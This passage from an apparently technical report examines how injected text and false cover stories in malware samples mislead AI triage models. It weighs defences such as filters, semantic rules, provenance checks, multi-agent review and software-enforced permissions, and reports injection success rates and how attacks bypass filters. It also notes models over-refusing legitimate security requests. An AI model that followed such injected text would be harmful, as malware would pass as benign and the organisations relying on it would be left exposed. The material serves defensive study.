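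The false alarms were even further from independence. The tools shared about 29, but would have shared at most three if they were independent. The 40 false alarms in the example are therefore its least reliable figure. If every harmless file that the model flags also had a signature hit, requiring both to agree would produce 999 false alarms.

Similar tools are more likely to make the same errors. Fanshawe and colleagues give the example of a bowel cancer test that found nine of ten cancers. If errors were independent, repeating the test should have raised detection to 99%, but the second test missed the same patient and detection stayed at 90%. Ten patients are too few for a precise rate. Running one model twice on the same file carries the same risk that the second run will repeat the first run's error.

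Using a different tool helps, though less than the independence formula predicts. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reviews by two different models found 85 of 150 known errors, more than the 64 found by two reviews from the same model but fewer than independence would predict. In *Diversity for Security* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues tested 26 antivirus engines on 1,599 malware samples. No single engine detected every sample, but 80 of the 325 possible pairs did. Even so, at least one sample got past 14 engines on the same day, which would almost never happen if the engines failed independently, each less than 10% of the time.

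Tools that examine different evidence should be less likely to fail on the same samples. Most of the malware that Saul and colleagues' behavioural rules missed had done little in the sandbox, often because it had detected the sandbox or crashed. The conventional classifier, which never ran the programs, mainly missed new malware families and new versions of old ones.

Injected text can also create shared errors. Choi and colleagues' cover story caused Windows Defender, as well as the model, to miss files it had previously detected. If the added text in the example halved the model's flags and also reduced the signature hits from 80 to 60, accepting a detection from either tool would catch 78 files, and requiring both would catch 27. With the signature hits still at 80, those figures would be 89 and 36.

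If the check for injected text is also a language model, it may share the analysis model's weaknesses. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was worth only about two independent votes, and that all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If the same wording deceived both the model and the check, so that the check spotted 20% of the injected files instead of 80%, the company in the example would catch 66.8 files instead of 76.7.

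### What a team has to measure

The detection rates of the individual tools are not enough to choose a decision rule. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that makers of medical tests typically do not report how their tests' errors depend on each other, and a security company that sells only one of the tools can't know this either. A team needs several figures from its own data:

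- How many known malicious files do both tools flag, only the signatures, only the model, or neither? Fanshawe and colleagues recommend publishing such a table, and the team needs another for harmless files.
- How do those numbers change when the malicious files contain injected text, including text that someone has revised after seeing the model's answers?
- How many attacks can the model remove from the queue entirely? Counting closed alerts is not enough. In Canale's limited design, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack without losing any of the 127 attacks.
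- How many injected files does the check find, and how many of the harmless files that reach it does it stop?
- What share of incoming files is malicious? Canale's simulation had about 49 attacks a day for 200 people, far more than a real company would face, so most cases the analysts opened were real attacks.

The number of files that both tools miss is the hardest to measure. It is only two of 100 in the example, so a team would need thousands of known malicious files, including some that other researchers discovered, to estimate it reliably.

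The team also has to test the assumption that analysts are right. Elastic, which makes software for searching and monitoring logs, reports that the verdicts of its own SOC's AI agents are 92% correct, up from 60%. It calculates this by comparing each verdict with the reason an analyst gave for closing the case, but the analysts see the agents' summary first and can accept the verdict with one click. If a cover story misled both the agents and the analyst, Elastic would count the verdict as correct. A team could avoid this by having analysts judge a sample of cases without seeing the model's output.

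## Controls that limit what injected text can do

A decision rule limits how many files depend on the model's answer. A company also needs controls for the files that still depend on it and for any tools the model can use. These controls are weakest when they rely on the model to protect itself and strongest when ordinary software enforces them, because that software does not follow instructions in the text it processes.

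### Instructions to distrust the evidence

Fetterman advises companies to build analysis tools that treat text inside a sample as evidence and never as instructions. The easiest way to try this is to state in the prompt that an attacker may have written the material and to mark it off as data. Both measures helped in the experiments on logs and cover stories, but Gemini still classified 15 malicious programs as safe after a warning.

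Santos-Grueiro found the same pattern for unsafe actions. The models proposed them in 15 of 40 cases when the prompt marked the program's text as data only, compared with 35 of 40 without this marking. The drop of 50 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 35 to 62.5, so the marking clearly helped, but the models still proposed the attacker's action in more than a third of cases.

More elaborate prompts may not add much. In an exploratory part of the study, with 11,520 calls to four models, Santos-Grueiro compared several ways of presenting the evidence. With no protection, the models adopted the planted claim or action in 38 of 480 cases. Combining stronger instructions, structured records, removal of prompt-like text and an automatic check of the answer reduced this to 28. But on a measure that also required the model to do its task correctly, this combination scored 71.7%, compared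 with 72.3% for a version that changed only the prompt and 70.4% for no protection.

All of these measures rely on the model to enforce them. The model also can't use a warning to identify which claims are false, because legitimate programs contain accurate descriptions of themselves too.

### Filters for injected text

A filter is meant to catch injected text before the model reads it. Fetterman is optimistic about filters, writing that such text "must always be plaintext and therefore is always detectable". This argument works well for text that attackers copy, such as FRUITSHELL's comment, because one simple YARA rule would match every copy.

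But a filter may not recognise everything that a model can read. In *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks*, Crawford and McClure (2026) followed up the Naval Postgraduate School's work on agents connected to Ghidra. They used 20 programs to test a pattern filter and a neural classifier, a model trained to sort text into malicious and harmless, and found that attacks bypassed both.

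The two positions are partly about different tasks. An analyst who suspects a file can search its text and will probably find the injected passage, so the passage is detectable in Talos's sense. An automatic filter has to pick it out from the file's other text in advance, without knowing how the attacker worded it.

False cover stories are even harder to filter, because they may contain no command or imitation system message. The same description can be true of a real security product and false of malware, so a filter cannot judge it from the wording alone. It would have to check the claim against the program's code or digital signature, which is a large part of the analysis the model was supposed to do.

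### Rules that match meaning

Some newer tools extend signatures from exact wording to meaning. Nabeel's *SYARA (Super YARA)* (2025) is a free software library that keeps YARA's format but allows four kinds of check in one rule:

1. A string check looks for exact words or patterns, as in ordinary YARA.
2. A similarity check turns the text and an example sentence into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and matches if the two are close enough.
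3. A classifier check uses a model trained to recognise a particular kind of text.
4. A language-model check asks a larger model to judge the text.

The library runs the checks that need little computation first and the more demanding ones only if they could still change the result. A sample rule for web pages matches only if a page contains formatting that hides text from visitors and triggers at least one check for injected instructions. The formatting requirement reduces false alarms from sites that merely discuss prompt injection.

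Nabeel (2026) reports in the conference talk *Detecting GenAI Threats at Scale with YARA-Like Semantic Rules* that this approach cut costs by 98.2% in a test on 10,000 web addresses. That figure does not measure how many attacks the rules missed. The talk's online summary spells the library's name SCIARA.

The sample rule would need changes before it could work on program files. Hidden text is suspicious on a web page but normal in a program, where users never see most of the strings. Matching by meaning should catch many rewordings of a known command, but not a cover story, which has a different meaning. A rule that looked for claims to be a security product would also match real security products. The last check has a further weakness because it gives the attacker's text to another language model.

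Agent Threat Rules is a similar project with an open format for rules about threats to AI agents. Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* reports that Cisco uses a set of these rules in production and that a Microsoft toolkit updates its copy every week. The rules address 78 of the 85 attack techniques (91.8%) in a catalogue called SAFE-MCP, but the share of real attacks they detect could be much lower.

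A hit from any of these filters is a good reason to escalate a file, but passing all of them is only weak evidence that the file is safe.

### Restricted output

Restricting the model's answer, for example to one of three labels, keeps a phishing link or an invented repair out of the report. But in Pandey and Bhujang's test on logs, this restriction made false claims of authority more effective at changing labels.

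The restriction also has to cover every part of the answer that someone will read. In Santos-Grueiro's tests with three reverse-engineering tools, ordinary software checked the claims in the structured part of each report. But in all 32 cases with a planted false claim, the model repeated the claim in the report's free-text field. Santos-Grueiro then had a fixed program write the reports using only the checked claims, and all 864 reports matched the check's decisions.

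An automatic check can also fail to test the relevant part of an answer. In the exploratory study, the check corrected none of the 28 answers that had adopted the planted claim or action. It examined a different part of the answer in 25 cases and did not cover the relevant field in the other three. A company can find this kind of mistake with little effort by running its check on some answers known to be wrong.

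### Tracing claims to their origin

Provenance checks compare the model's claims with a record of where the evidence came from. They are most useful against the false corroboration that Santos-Grueiro observed, in which three tools correctly extracted the same injected text and so seemed to confirm it.

Santos-Grueiro's solution gives every record, or piece of tool output, an identifier. A table that the model cannot change stores the place in the program that each record came from and the steps by which a tool produced it. The model has to cite identifiers for each claim, and ordinary software then decides whether to accept the claim:

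1. The software looks up the cited records. An identifier that is not in the table cannot support a claim.
2. It keeps only records of the right kind. A string can show that certain words are in the file, but a claim about what the program did needs a recorded event from a run.
3. It groups records that come from the same place or from a recorded common source.
4. It counts each group once. If too few groups remain, it downgrades the claim to a hypothesis or marks it as insufficiently supported.

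In the reports that combined the three tools, the software accepted all 32 false claims without the third step. With that step added, it accepted none of them and still accepted all 32 claims that had proper support. In an earlier test on 20 other programs, grouping reduced the number of accepted false claims from 23 of 40 to none, and the software still accepted all 40 supported claims.

Grouping is very likely the cause, because Santos-Grueiro applied both versions of the check to identical reports. When each record received its own made-up origin, the check with grouping made the same decisions as the check without it in all 384 cases.

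The table has to record both where findings appeared and how they were derived. In half of the 32 reports, the three records pointed to different places in the program but had a common source. Grouping by place alone accepted all 16 of those false claims. A pipeline that merges its tools' output into plain text before recording the findings' locations and sources cannot reliably reconstruct them later.

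Grouping cannot find links that nobody recorded, and separate groups aren't necessarily independent, since one attacker may have written the whole file. Grouping also left the six false claims about clean programs unchanged. In the earlier test, it raised the share of answers that were both safe and successful from 40.6% to 47.8%, so more than half still failed at least one requirement. The study tested only two models, and all the programs were harmless and written for the study.

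An agent's saved notes can cause similar problems if an old guess later looks like an established fact. In eight of 16 cases, a model labeled an unsupported finding as confirmed when submitting it to be saved, and the software downgraded all eight. Neither model later tried to upgrade a saved guess without new evidence, so the study did not test whether the software would block such an upgrade.

### Models that check each other

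In SentinelOne's checking system, which the company described in March 2026, four tool agents work under an orchestrator and another agent writes the report. The orchestrator and report writer run on Claude Opus 4.6 and the tool agents run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the system compares several tools but uses only one company's models.

The tool agents work one after another. Each checks the earlier agents' findings with its own tool and must record whether it agrees. In a second round, the agents review one another's claims in a different order, and the report includes only findings that survive this review. Every capability in the report must come with a program address and a code excerpt, which a human analyst can look up.

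Checking findings across tools catches errors that come from a single tool, such as the garbled server address and the invented "download" command. It can also recover a finding that most tools missed. In one sample, only the Ghidra agent found a set of scrambled strings at first, and the other agents confirmed them when asked specifically whether Ghidra was right. These are selected examples, and SentinelOne gives no overall error rate.

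Agreement between these agents is much weaker evidence than agreement between four separate analyses. Each agent reads the earlier agents' conclusions before giving its own, and SentinelOne describes the result as a "cumulative evidence chain rather than independent votes". The tool agents also run the same model, so all four may make the same mistake, and a false statement in the file can still reach each of them.

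Passing findings between agents may even help an attacker. If injected text misleads the first agent, the second receives the false claim as another agent's finding. Santos-Grueiro cites an experiment by Chang and colleagues in which attacks on GPT-4o led to code execution in 2–4% of cases with a single agent and 72–80% in Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents. SentinelOne tells its agents to be highly sceptical of one another, which could reduce the problem, but it reports no test with injected text.

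A company that wants agreement between agents to be more reliable could have them reach their conclusions separately, use models from different developers, and give one of them different evidence, such as a sandbox record. It could also check whether several findings rest on the same string by comparing the addresses that SentinelOne already requires.

### Permissions outside the model

Permissions work even when the model has been completely misled, because ordinary software controls whether an action takes place. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the model can only request an action. It must name a tool from a fixed list, give inputs of a permitted kind, state a purpose and cite the records behind the request. The software checks the request against what the analyst has allowed. It denies direct access to the command line and any program path or network address that the attacker has chosen.

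When the prompt presented the program's text only as data, the models still proposed 15 unsafe actions, and the software denied all of them. It allowed all 40 matching requests that came from the analyst, so it was not simply blocking every request.

Fifteen cases would be too few to estimate a model's error rate, but a fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same request. The remaining risk is that the people who wrote the rule overlooked a dangerous request or gave a permitted tool limits that are too loose. The later test with output from real tools adds no evidence on this, because neither model proposed the unsafe action, so the software had nothing to deny.

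Permission to act also doesn't ensure good analysis. Only eight of the 40 tasks the analyst requested met the study's standard for success.

Leaving fewer decisions to the model can also limit what injected text can do. SentinelOne uses fixed scripts that export everything each tool can extract, including all strings and imported functions. It chose them partly because a model that decides what to request will miss things and because one function could take 15 to 50 separate requests. The scripts should also make it harder for injected text to steer an agent away from the incriminating part of a program, since the agent receives that part anyway.

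Limiting a model's tools does not prevent a false verdict, because a model that can only write text can still call malware benign. But a company can require permission to close an alert or clear a file, and have ordinary software refuse it when a precise detection signature has matched or when a program that claims to come from a known company lacks that company's digital signature. Canale's limited design applied the same principle by sending certain alerts to analysts whatever the model concluded.

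### How well current models resist injection

These controls would matter less if models reliably ignored injected text, and developers report steady progress toward that. The Decoder reports results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the tests Anthropic ran on the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covers the three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna).

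| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's injection test, up to 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Same | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Same | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks through chat | about 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks through tools and outside content | 3.77% |
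| GPT-5.6 Terra | Same | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Same | 2.94% |

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document.

VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in June and found that the developers used different tests and published different kinds of results, so the figures do not show which company's models are safer. GPT-5.6's own results differ by a factor of about 75 between direct attacks and attacks through outside content, which is the kind that analysis agents face.

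These sources name settings such as web browsing, coding and computer use, but none names malware triage or alert analysis. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), reporting on a large public competition in indirect prompt injection, describe the danger for agents that process emails, documents and code repositories. Processing code repositories is the closest of these to a security team's work, but writing software from a repository is a different task from deciding whether a program is malicious.

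Tests like these generally count an attack as successful only when the model follows the attacker's instructions, so a model with a 0% attack success rate could still be misled by a false cover story.

Results also depend on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With an independent 17.8% chance per attempt, practically every attack would have succeeded by then, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others. Malware authors can also make many attempts by sending a new file each time.

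A security team's queries may not go to the model it chose. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards send queries on some topics, including cybersecurity, to the older Opus 4.8. In Gray Swan's test, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 about twice as often as against Fable 5. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's article on the later Fable 5.1, reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests had run on the fallback model. Malware analysis seems more likely than most work to trigger this switch, so a company should record which model answered and test that one as well.

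### Refusals and failed analyses

A model's refusal to analyze a file is not evidence that the file is clean. Zscaler advises escalating refused files, and the same should apply when an analysis crashes, times out or returns an empty answer.

Refusals also happen without an attacker. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that the model's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily set a wider safety margin on cybersecurity while it worked to reduce false alarms. In cybersecurity tests with Claude Code, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused legitimate requests more often than Sonnet 4.6.

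A model may refuse without explaining why. Reco, a security company, tested two models on several kinds of attack and gave them nearly identical safety scores. Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with only 1% for Opus 4.8, which usually explained what was wrong with the injected instruction. Reco was deliberately attacking the models, so the rate for ordinary malware is probably much lower. But a scanner that counts the findings in an empty response gets zero, the same as for a clean file.

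Failures in other software can be just as misleading. In SentinelOne's early tests, the scripts that ran the reverse-engineering tools printed "Analysis complete" even when a tool had failed to open the program. The agent then read an empty file and produced nonsensical findings. SentinelOne changed the scripts to stop with an error message, which signals to the orchestrator that there is nothing to interpret.

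A safer scanner gives every file the status "not analysed" at the start and changes it to a verdict only if:

- every required tool finished without an error
- the log shows which model answered, and the company has approved that model for the task
- the answer is complete and in the expected format
- the answer contains an explicit verdict.

The scanner escalates everything else. Santos-Grueiro followed a similar principle when scoring the models and never counted a missing or unclear answer as safe.

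Escalation can add substantially to analysts' workload. If the model in Nextron Systems' pipeline refused 5% of the packages it reads, analysts would have about 230 more to review each day, on top of their usual 100 or so.

A company can reduce the load by first trying another approved model or a sandbox. It can also look for a model with fewer restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working on cybersecurity can apply for Mythos, which is the same model as Fable without some of its safeguards. If a second model classifies the file as malicious, the company can act on that result. If it classifies the file as benign, the first model's refusal remains unexplained, and the file should still go through a check that does not depend on a language model.

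Signatures can help with repeated refusals. Once an analyst has confirmed that a comment was put in a file to stop the analysis, a YARA rule for that comment can flag every later copy before a model reads it.
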